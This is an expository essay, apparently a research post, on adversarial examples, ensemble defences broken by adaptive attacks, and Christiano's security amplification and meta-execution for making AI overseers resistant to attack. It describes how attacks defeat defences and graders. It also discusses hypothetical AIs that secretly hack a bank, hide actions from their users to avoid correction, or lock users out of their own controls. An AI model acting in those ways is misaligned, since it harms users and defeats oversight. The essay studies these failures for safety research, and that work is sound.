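*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, roughly as if they were adding up weighted pixel values. Even a colour picture with 32 pixels on each side contains 3,072 values. If each value changes slightly and every change pushes the total the same way, the combined effect is about 55 times larger than that of random changes of the same size, which mostly cancel. Models that learn similar weights will then be vulnerable to the same changes.

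*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far two models' weaknesses overlap. An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels can change in 784 independent directions. For one pair of simple networks, an average of 44 independent directions fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, the numbers were 15 and 2. Even so, random mixtures of such directions fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

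They also measured how far a picture has to change before a model changes its answer. Most pairs of models changed their answers at similar distances. In one pair of networks, the first changed its answer at an average distance of 1.64, and the second changed within about 0.32 of that. An attacker who goes slightly further than necessary to fool one model will therefore often fool both.

Transfer isn't inevitable, though. Tramèr and colleagues built a modified set of digits on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. So the models in an ensemble could in principle have different weaknesses, even if each is easy to fool.

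In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the weaknesses that separately trained models usually share to the training data. A photograph of a dog contains patterns that people use, such as ears and a tail, and others that people can't see but that still help to predict the label. A model trained only for accuracy learns both kinds, and a slight alteration to the photograph can reverse the invisible ones.

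They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They altered each training picture slightly, so that an ordinary model assigned it to a new class chosen at random.
2. They relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, most of the labels were now wrong.
3. They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

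The new model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all the pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible patterns pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still scored 43.7%, which it could only have done by learning the invisible patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original model. We would expect this if adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same invisible patterns.

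Accurate models trained on the same data tend to learn the same useful patterns, whatever their design, so adding more of them to an ensemble won't remove the weakness.

But some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one trained model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are useful features. A vote among separately trained models should help against bugs that only one member has. An attacker would then look for weaknesses the members share.

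### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences could make a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

The first combination classifies a picture three times (as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing) and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. He and colleagues were able to alter every picture they tried so that it fooled the classifier without raising the alarm. On CIFAR-10, these alterations were smaller than those that beat colour reduction used alone.

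The second combination has one classifier for all the classes and a set of specialists for classes that attacks often confuse. Its developers assumed that an attacker couldn't fool them all at once, but He and colleagues altered digits so that every relevant member gave the same wrong label, which gave the group maximum confidence in that label. The alterations were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network, but still small.

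For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different teams had designed, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. On their measure of distance, the alteration needed to fool the system rose by 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but a person still couldn't see it. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

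The developers' original results for the first two combinations were misleading because they came from standard attacks, which were not designed to overcome the defence.

### Training members to disagree

Other researchers tried to keep adversarial examples from transferring by training the members of a group to differ. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested three such ensembles on CIFAR-10. The percentages are robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the group still labels correctly under attack:

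| How the members differ | Developers' result | Re-test | Problem with the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rank the wrong labels differently | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped too early |
| Each answers a different yes-or-no question, and the pattern of answers gives the label | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic misdirected the attack |
| They calculate with different numerical precision, then vote | 13.5% | 1.5% | It used only standard attacks |

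The third ensemble's developers had reported 13.5% for alterations about three times as large as those in the re-test, so the 1.5% is even worse than it looks.

Most attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the answer. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, so these attacks fail and the defence looks stronger than it is. This is called gradient masking.

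The second ensemble showed clear signs of this. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% even when the attack could change every pixel by half its full range. Changes that large can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no classifier can tell from a grey square what the original picture showed. The attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find a bad input, so hiding adversarial examples would improve security by his measure if they stayed hidden. But Tramèr and colleagues found them with well-known techniques. They also broke ten other recent defences in the same paper, although the developers of nearly all thirteen had tried attacks tailored to their own defence.

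### A multi-scale ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Classifiers attached to its intermediate layers vote along with the final one. They had noticed that an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

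They also changed how the group combines its members' scores. If the scores are averaged, an attacker can succeed by making one member extremely confident. Their rule rescales the scores and then uses a middle or near-top score for each label, so one extreme score can't decide the result. Kalai and colleagues took the middle of three probabilities for a similar reason.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without training on adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 result was close to the best at the time, and the CIFAR-100 result exceeded the previous best.

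A first re-test brought robust accuracy down to almost zero, but the re-test was wrong. As Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains, its code let alterations build up from round to round until they could be 20 times the permitted size. The corrected version, by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the publicly released code and 100 test pictures from each collection:

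| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Standard set of attacks (AutoAttack) | 62% | 48% |
| Attacks tailored to the defence | 11% | 14% |

The cause was again gradient masking. The random noise and the voting rule made the gradient so erratic that standard attacks got stuck. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by modifying the network so that every picture had an adversarial example within the permitted limit. The attack from the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the pictures.

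Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident in their network's robustness because, when they optimized a picture so that the network classified it as a particular object, the result looked like that object to people. Robust networks often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can have it without being robust.

Fort replied that a stronger version of the ensemble kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a properly limited attack, though he called the figure preliminary. He also argued that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the network that an altered picture of a house showed a road and that an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. Two pictures and a short list of possible labels are weak evidence, but his point is reasonable, because if an alteration also fools people, the network's answer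 isn't obviously a fault.

### Where ensembles stand now

Adversarial training, in which a model learns the right labels for adversarial examples, is still the standard defence according to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one adversarially trained network with a recent add-on kept 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack. The multi-scale ensemble kept only 11% and 14% against tailored attacks, though the tests aren't identical.

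Rankings can hide this difference. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack and lists 98 models for the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10. The multi-scale ensemble did well against AutoAttack, so an ensemble with a good score still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

One benefit of ensembles has held up in an outside test, but it is mainly a gain in accuracy on unaltered pictures. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked several published defences on CIFAR-10. An ensemble called MixedNUTS correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures and 59.2% of altered ones, while a single robust network scored 89.0% and 63.5%.

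Researchers are still trying to make ensemble members fail differently. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists several successors to the diversity training that Tramèr and colleagues broke, including methods that directly reduce transfer between members. *DRIFT* (2025) trains a set of filters for this purpose and reports that examples made for one filter rarely fool another. Low transfer is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a picture that fools all the filters at once.

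Making each model in an ensemble more robust can also make the models more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how sharply a model's output can change made each model more robust, but also made adversarial examples transfer more often, which weakened the ensemble. It proposes LOTOS, which reduces transfer and makes the ensemble more resistant to attackers who can't see inside the models. This fits an earlier result in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where adversarial training helped networks resist transferred examples, except those made for other adversarially trained networks.

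Adversarial examples also transfer between language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers who adapt to a language model's defences have repeatedly broken them.

Developers can't easily check that a group has no shared weaknesses, because they would have to find every region where the members' adversarial examples overlap. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) concludes that this may be infeasible. A group can pass every test its developers think of and still have a shared weakness.

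## Security amplification and meta-execution

The image ensembles failed partly because all the members saw the attacker's picture and shared weaknesses. Training the members differently didn't solve this. Christiano's approach to security amplification keeps the members identical and changes what each one sees.

### The problem stated exactly

The problem of security amplification is to take an agent A that answers in a second and use many calls to it, along with any other tools, to build a much more secure agent A⁺, which may take a day to answer. Christiano defines an agent's security as how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly, meaning roughly that it fails to do even approximately what its user wants.

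Even without a human attacker, how hard it is to find an input that makes A fail matters more than how often such inputs turn up by chance. If A grades another AI system's reports during training, random reports may almost never trick it into giving top marks. But training favours whatever gets high marks, so it acts as a search for reports that trick A. Christiano particularly wanted secure graders, so that weak but well-behaved agents could safely guide a powerful search.

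The difficulty of finding an attack has no single scale. An attack may be hard to find by guessing but easy for someone who can experiment on a copy of the agent. Christiano therefore asks only that each round make attacks significantly harder to find in some sense.

He wants each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs a week to find a bad input for A. Doubling that time each round would raise it to about 20,000 years after 20 rounds, while adding a week each round would raise it to only 21 weeks.

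A must be fairly secure to begin with. Christiano thinks the method probably can't help if random inputs often make A fail. He considers people secure enough to start from because other people can't reliably exploit them. That is debatable because some confidence tricks work so well.

Security amplification is meant to remove the weaknesses that a model inherits from people, such as falling for threats or trickery. Even a perfect method would leave other flaws in place, because distillation trains a fast model to imitate A⁺ after each round, and this training can add new weaknesses. These can include mistakes that don't come from imitating people, such as a classifier calling a dog a car after an invisible change to the picture. At best, then, the final model is as secure as the training method can make it.

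### How meta-execution works

Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution, builds a decision-making machine out of copies of A. The copies answer a long series of small questions about what should happen next, and no single copy decides what to do about the whole input.

The copies communicate through messages made of text and pointers. A pointer stands for another message, or for an agent, without showing its contents. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up thinking, gives a simple example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. One copy asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the copy that receives the question sees only "What is #1 * #2?" It can open either pointer, or pass one on unopened and ask another copy whether #1 equals 1. A short message can also stand for a whole book by containing the first sentence and a pointer to the rest.

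A copy can do four things:

- Look at a message by opening a pointer. Any pointers inside that message stay closed.
- Spawn a new copy of the agent that has not yet seen anything.
- Ask an agent a question and see its reply.
- Reply to whoever asked, which ends the copy's own work.

Agents and data never change once they are created. When a copy asks an agent a question, the original agent stays the same, and the copy gets a pointer to a new version that remembers the exchange. The copy can put its next question to either version. Similarly, sorting a list produces a new list and leaves the old one unchanged. Christiano chose this design because a copy that could alter shared data would need to know how all the other copies were using it. If the data can't change, the copy only has to work out which reply would help the asker.

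A budget limits the total work. The first copy might start with a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation. A copy that asks a question also hands over part of its budget, and the agent that answers returns whatever it didn't use. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, though its reply can be a request for more.

Finally, software turns the last reply, which may be full of pointers, into an action by asking narrower and narrower questions. What text should the system output? What is its first character? What is that character's numerical code? Is that number zero, and is it even? Repeatedly halving the number, rounding down and asking again would identify it. The letter N has the code 78, so the answers about whether the number is even or odd would be even, odd, odd, odd, even, even, odd. If a copy replies to a yes-or-no question with anything else, the software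 asks again.

### A sentence that nobody reads

Suppose a user sends the sentence "The ferry that the storm damaged in March will sail again on Friday" and asks when the ferry will sail. Some of the copies might do the following, with square brackets marking unopened pointers:

| Copy | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What should the agent reply to [input]?" | Learns from another copy that the input is [a question] about [a sentence], and asks copy 2 for the answer |
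| 2 | "What is the answer to [question], according to [sentence]?" | Asks other copies what the parts mean |
| 3 | "What does the phrase with [these eight words] mean?" | Replies "[A vehicle] that suffered [damage]" |
| 4 | "What does the phrase with [these five words] mean?" | Replies "Will [travel again] on [a day]" |
| 5 | "What kind of word is 'Friday'?" | Replies "The name of a day" |
| 6 | "Does [question] ask for [the vehicle], [the action] or [the day]?" | Asks about the question's meaning, then replies "The day" |

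Copy 2 then replies with the pointer to the day, copy 1 passes it on, and the software converts it to the text "Friday". No copy in the table has read more than one word of the user's message.

The table leaves out most of the work. For instance, copy 2 isn't told where to divide the sentence. In a sketch for a similar sentence, Christiano has the system try every possible division, ask for the plausible meanings of both parts, and judge which combinations make sense. The ferry sentence has 13 words, so it can be divided in 12 places, and most of the parts can be divided again. Trying every division at every level takes 531,441 questions about what a phrase means. The sentence contains only 91 different runs of consecutive words, so the system would do much better to reuse its answers.

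Christiano calls the question to copy 1 a level of indirection. In *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, Donovan asks whether this step mainly provides security, while splitting questions mainly provides capability. That seems largely right. Without indirection, the first copy would have to read the user's question before splitting it, so an attack in the question would reach that copy at once.

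### Making honest copies write the attack

The attacker controls the input, but only a few copies read any of it directly, and only in small pieces. The rest read what other copies write, and those copies try not to write anything that would make a reader misbehave. To succeed, an attacker has to find an input that leads honest copies to write the attack themselves.

Christiano hoped this would be much harder than attacking one copy. In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), he restated the hope in terms of complexity, saying that large questions would break into pieces too simple to contain an attack. But in 2016 he had said that the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the agents well-behaved, and that even if it could, it would be hard to tell whether it improved security. He examined three hypothetical weaknesses, looking for one that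 would be no harder to exploit after a round of amplification.

### A phrase that breaks the agent

Suppose A fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". To make the case harder, Christiano supposes that A also fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A might then fail after reading "not playing so", because it imagines how the phrase could end.

A clever enough group might discover this weakness and screen for it, but Christiano doesn't count that as a solution, because the defence has to work against attackers who are smarter than the defender and know of weaknesses it hasn't found.

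Under meta-execution, different copies of the AI can open the words "not", "playing" and "solitaire". Later copies work with something like "the claim that [a person] isn't doing [an activity]", so the group can understand the sentence without any copy seeing all three words together.

But the copies also write many messages of their own, and an attacker can try to influence what they write. For example, a message might describe someone who has just put away a pack of cards and ask what that person is no longer doing. Christiano proposes that the copies behave partly at random, so that nobody can reliably make them write a particular unusual phrase. If an attack works in only one run in 100, it is a random failure, which reliability amplification can reduce.

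This works only if the phrases that make A fail are unusual. If A failed on the words "one more", the copies would soon write them by accident. Christiano reasonably says that such an agent isn't secure enough to start with, but nobody knows whether all the weaknesses of real agents are obscure enough. Small risks also add up over a long chain of calls, so even an unusual phrase may eventually appear.

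Treating every word of a long message this carefully would be very slow. Christiano would spread the work over several rounds, with one round splitting a message into sentences and another splitting sentences into words.

### An argument that persuades at every level

Handling words carefully can't protect the group from a bad argument, because the copies eventually have to judge whether the argument is right. Christiano imagines an agent that usually becomes better informed by hearing people's arguments, but now has to assess arguments from something much smarter, some of which might convince it of almost anything.

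He suggests that the copies judge the argument in outline. One copy might see only the question "Does [conclusion] follow from [premise 1] and [premise 2]?" If other copies report that the premises have the form "all [x] are [y]" and "[z] is an [x]", it can accept that "[z] is a [y]" without knowing what the pointers stand for or seeing any emotive language.

The outline could wrongly persuade the group in two ways. A copy might open a single step, find it convincing and approve it by mistake, in which case another round of amplification could split that step further. Or every step might look fine while the sequence as a whole is misleading. The group could then examine an outline of how it reached its judgment, and then an outline of that examination.

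An attacker would therefore need an argument that still persuades the group at each of these levels. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, no number of rounds of security amplification can make attacks harder to find than that argument.

Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as unreasonable. He considers an evaluation wrong if someone who fully understood how it worked would not think they should have been persuaded. By that standard, it isn't wrong to be persuaded by an argument that convinces at every level.

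The conclusion can still be false. For example, an attacker might argue that a project will poison a city's water, that people should stop anything that poisons a city's water, and that they should therefore sabotage the project. The logic may hold in any number of outlines, but the conclusion depends on whether the project really will poison the water, and the copies can't learn that by looking at the argument more abstractly. They need reliable evidence, and an attacker may be able to fake evidence too.

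Christiano thought it much more likely that meta-execution would fail earlier, because the copies would be unable to judge arguments in outline and would have to read them directly.

### An intuition that nobody can take apart

Sometimes a person can answer a question within 20 seconds but can't explain the answer. The copies may have to rely on such intuitions, and some of these intuitions will be badly wrong. Christiano gives the example of someone who reads a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics and responds irrationally. An attacker could arrange a problem so that the outcome depends on a question the copies get wrong in this way.

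The copies can't split the intuition, but they can use it carefully. They can ask the same question with many details changed, compare the responses to similar questions, and look for signs that intuition is unreliable in this kind of case. They can also treat the response as one piece of evidence. For example, if a story makes an agent feel that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a reason to consider the action seriously, but not to do it regardless of the consequences.

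Changing the details won't help if every story about torture makes the agent panic. Capping the weight of each intuition is a better defence, since it limits the damage even when nobody knows what is wrong. But it also weakens good intuitions, and the copies may need other intuitions to tell good ones from bad ones.

Christiano again questioned whether a response that passed all these checks should count as a vulnerability, though he didn't think this was clearly a reason to worry less.

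### Why meta-execution can't work on its own

Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, but he didn't explain why. Based on his other writing, a likely reason is that people have abilities they can't split into steps.

Wei Dai proposed the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples may translate a sentence easily without being able to describe how. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano suggests splitting the task anyway and accepting worse translations, since no translator sees the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the agent may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that a large enough group of such overseers could still become very capable by learning from outside sources, including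 human experts. Those sources carry risks too, as he acknowledges, so the security problem partly returns.

A reply to that post argues that corrigibility may be like translation, because people who try to be helpful rely on a sense of what others want that they can't fully put into words. A system that sees requests only in small pieces might take them too literally without detecting the mistake. This would be much worse than a bad translation, because Christiano's whole plan depends on the copies being corrigible.

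Christiano also granted that some problems require trial and error. If someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and shows only its inputs and outputs, working out the circuit eventually requires guessing and checking. A system that learns this way will contain rules that work for no visible reason, and its designers will need a separate argument that those rules are safe. Meta-execution could still do part of the work in such a system, even if it isn't enough on its own.

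An entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach raised a different problem. Meta-execution can in principle run any computer program, so a group flexible enough to be useful might treat a malicious input as a program and run it. Each copy would carry out one harmless-looking step, but the attacker would control their combined effect. Hackers already do something similar when they take over software by chaining fragments of its own code. Splitting the input among copies could even help the attacker, because no copy would see enough of it to detect anything suspicious.

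### Experiments with people

Christiano wrote a program in which a person can play the part of the copies, and spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. He came away significantly more optimistic about the security of meta-execution, but unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. He based these views on impressions, not measurements. He also proposed testing directly whether people could make decisions by meta-execution without any of them ever encountering a chosen simple idea, even on inputs designed to bring it up.

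Ought's experiments addressed the more basic question of whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants split questions into subquestions and usually had 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought decided that the time limit caused unnecessary panic and replaced it with a limit on how much text each person could read and write, for example 400 characters. It expected that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, but suspected that the experiments hadn't yet reached the hard part.

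In a second experiment, people worked on programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. It's hard to know how much splitting the work contributed to this low success rate, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone and some introduced bugs that their successors inherited.

Ought (2020) came closer to Christiano's second test case by asking whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim out of quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Judges then saw a single step each, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.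 The best results were:

| What the judges evaluated | Verdicts that were right | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim, given quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Subclaims given quotations, and the claim given subclaims | 69% | 91% | 42% |

These figures look better than they should because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results. With two other rules, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. There were only about 50 arguments, and judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely. Ought couldn't tell whether splitting the arguments further had made a real difference.

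The arguments for false claims were deliberately misleading, though nobody tried to make the judges misbehave, and some succeeded because the judges saw so little. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this, including a mention that one of them had graduated from college, was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted, and found that eight got through partly because the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing.

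## Does breaking questions into parts make attacks harder?

Ought's judges accepted some false claims because each of them saw too little. Christiano was relying on the same limitation for protection, since a copy that reads only a small piece of an attack may not fall for it. In 2018 he turned this hope into an argument about complexity, with four premises:

1. The group can split any question above some base level of complexity into simpler questions.
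2. No question at or below the base level contains an attack on a single copy.
3. If every copy behaves corrigibly, so does the group.
4. A group that works this way can still do the job.

The simplest question that makes a single copy misbehave lies above the base level, so the group splits it into parts. Each part is simpler than the simplest attack, so none of them is an attack. Every copy therefore behaves well, and so does the group. An input can make the group misbehave only if it is so complex that one of its parts still works as an attack, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on a single copy.

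Usefulness plays no role in that reasoning. A group that refused to answer anything would be perfectly secure, but nobody would want it.

### Measuring complexity

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to turn up at random. He imagines picking a random question using any strategy that isn't actively malicious, such as typing random characters, asking about an event in his life, or sorting all possible questions into categories and tossing coins to choose among them. Half the time, he would make up a random question, imagine the group answering it, and pick one of the subquestions that came up.

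Write µ(Q) for the probability that he ends up with question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question he would pick one time in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits, and each extra bit makes a question half as likely.

The more complex an attack is, the harder it is to find. Finding a particular 40-bit attack by drawing random questions would take about a trillion draws on average. Christiano extends the measure to people who choose their questions. Someone who draws a million random questions and submits the most promising one has applied at most 20 bits of selection, so the chance of submitting that attack is at most about one in a million.

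If every split removes at least one bit of complexity from a question, each round of amplification makes the simplest attack at least one bit more complex, which at least doubles the number of random questions needed to find it. Christiano wanted security amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding attacks in this way.

But an attacker with a copy of the model doesn't have to draw questions at random. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, the attacker can calculate the gradient once to find whether to raise or lower each value. That single calculation can amount to 3,072 bits of selection. High complexity in Christiano's sense protects a system from attackers who mostly have to guess.

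### When a part is simpler than the whole

Suppose the group splits Q into N subquestions, and Q′ is one of them. Other questions may lead to Q′ as well. In Christiano's example, "When did [a] happen?" could help to settle whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression or a consequence of the Spanish flu. Call every question that leads to Q′ a parent. Half of all random picks start from a random question and take one of its N subquestions, so µ(Q′) is at least

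(the parents' combined probability) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is larger than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this if Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, or 2^(−5). Someone who saw only Q′ should therefore have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent, which means each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

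The guarantee depends heavily on how many parents a subquestion has. If there are 16 subquestions and all the parents are equally likely, it works out as follows:

| Parents of Q′ | Complexity of Q′ compared with its parent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 bits higher |
| 32 | No higher |
| 100 | At least 1.6 bits lower |
| 1,000 | At least 4.9 bits lower |

Pointers help here because, to the copy that reads it, "When did [a] happen?" could be about any of countless events. A subquestion that quotes most of its parent discards almost no information, and may even count as more complex than the parent. Splitting a question into more parts also raises the number of bits each part has to discard, to about 11 with 1,000 subquestions.

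Christiano thought the real situation was better than this guarantee. A short, everyday subquestion is likely to come up on its own, even if it has few parents. The questions that reach the group also vary, which in effect gives each subquestion more parents.

He was nevertheless sure that this was the wrong definition of complexity. He thought a better one would depend on splitting questions so that the network linking them to their subquestions is a "small set expander", in which every small group of points has many links leading out of it. This presumably appealed to him because an attacker who chose from a small set of strange questions would still produce subquestions that many ordinary questions share. He called the analysis important and expected to return to it. Without a working definition, nobody can prove or refute the premise that every complex question splits into simpler ones.

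### Are the base questions safe?

The premise that base questions contain no attacks is easier to test. Christiano imagined people searching for simple attacks on a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has been told about every known problem. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce about two million. Christiano guessed that people trying to write attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If they find attacks 50 times as often, ten people could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions in a year, and they would only have to try the promising ones on the expert.

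Christiano would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful expert, and he suspected that the expert could learn to resist any that it did find. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions (27 bits) contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30 (100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear, and the argument depends on that number.

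A search that found no attacks would also clear fewer questions than one might expect. If 100 million random questions contain no attack, testers can be 95% confident that all attacks together have a probability below about three in 100 million, and so that any single attack has a complexity above 25 bits. At most 2^25 questions, or about 34 million, can have a complexity of 25 bits or less. Christiano's impoverished overseer has to answer the billion most common questions, and clearing all of those would take at least three billion random draws.

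The AI model that learns to imitate the expert may have weaknesses the expert lacks, so testers would have to search for attacks on the model too.

### Well-behaved copies in a badly behaved group

Christiano treated the group's behaviour as a tangent but also an important open question. He described two ways a group could go wrong even if every copy meant well.

One risk is that harmful patterns could spread as copies pass ideas and methods to one another. Copies might repeat a piece of advice because they find it convincing, whether or not it helps the user, much as people pass on chain letters. Christiano worried that such patterns could become powerful and pursue goals of their own. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably prevent this, since both can be applied to groups, but he lacked the tools to analyse it and found the subject confusing.

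The other is that the copies could build a harmful optimizer by accident. Suppose one copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to them. Both questions sound harmless. But if the description covers only the user's wish for a lower heating bill, the best behaviour may be to turn the heating off and lock the thermostat so that the user can't turn it back on. This could happen even if every copy answered its own question correctly and none decided to take control away from the user.

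Christiano later said that even a very good model of the user's values wouldn't make the second question safe. The copy should instead ask what it should do, given its best guess about those values. This wording allows for the guess to be wrong, so the right answer may be to check with the user first.

In a reply to *Prize for probable problems* (2018), the post that announced Christiano's contest, Eric Langlois thought it was easy to slip into such optimization. A group that keeps asking what an action would lead to, and how good that outcome would be, is carrying out a search. The search will go wrong if people misjudge some of the outcomes.

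So the copies need to know which kinds of question lead to trouble, as well as having good intentions. Christiano didn't expect people to work out which kinds these are without progress in theory. William Saunders, who took part in the same discussions, pointed out that developers would at least have plenty of time to prepare. A copy sees little and thinks briefly while the system is running, but developers can train the overseers at length beforehand, write them a manual, and test them with misleading questions. That should help with mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

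Christiano later became less convinced that corrigibility was the right way to think about what happens inside the group, though he still thought it was a good way to describe how the finished system should treat its user. This premise probably has the least support of the four.

### Knowledge that works only on whole sentences

Wei Dai objects that when the group splits a question, it can lose access to knowledge its members have. In Dai's translation example, translators may be able to use their knowledge of French only when they see whole sentences in context, so people who see a word or two at a time can't use it.

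Christiano thought that small steps could still achieve a lot. In his sketch of translation, copies list the possible meanings of a phrase, look for sentences in a database that use it, and judge which meaning fits. Other copies combine the meanings of neighbouring phrases, and others find words for the result in the new language.

Dai answered that this replaces one skill with another that may be harder to learn. In 2018, a model could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but Dai knew of none that could learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate. Language models have since become far more capable, so that example is dated, but the general problem remains. Dai also argued that a model might learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from measurements, while a group that splits the task into understandable steps might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics.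 Christiano agreed that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. When it is much harder, he thought the group would have to rely on patterns that happen to work, as it would with the circuit hidden in a box.

Small steps also make it harder to learn from mistakes. When an ordinary neural network mistranslates a sentence, training adjusts every part of the network slightly, but with a huge tree of small questions, somebody has to find the step that caused the error. Saunders suggested working back through the tree from the corrected answer and asking at each step which replies should have been different. Dai doubted this would work, because several changes could often correct the same mistake, and no copy would understand enough of the sentence to choose between them.

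Dai also wrote the reply that compared corrigibility to translation, and this is the most serious form of the objection. In Dai's account, somebody who tries to be corrigible does roughly this:

1. Builds a picture of the user from the available information and from what they know about people in general.
2. Uses that picture to work out what the request means.
3. Chooses an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control.

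An overseer who handles only small pieces would lack much of the judgment these steps need. For example, if a user wrote "Make sure nobody can get into my account", the overseer might lock the user out too.

Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't understand that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it did something like hiding the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He expected a competent agent to avoid such an obvious mistake, and thought one such mistake wouldn't stop the user from correcting the agent later. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that a corrigible group could still do things its user would find appalling.

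### Learning from outside

Dai had two replies to Christiano's hope that the group could learn what it lacked from outside sources. First, if the original copies contribute only the ability to carry out literal-minded tasks, it is unclear why anyone should build a group out of them instead of training a model directly on those sources. Second, learning from other people brings back the original problem. Showing them large amounts of material at once may expose them to an attack, and the group would then learn their corrupted ideas of helpfulness, but if it shows them only small pieces, it won't get the knowledge that works only on whole inputs. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

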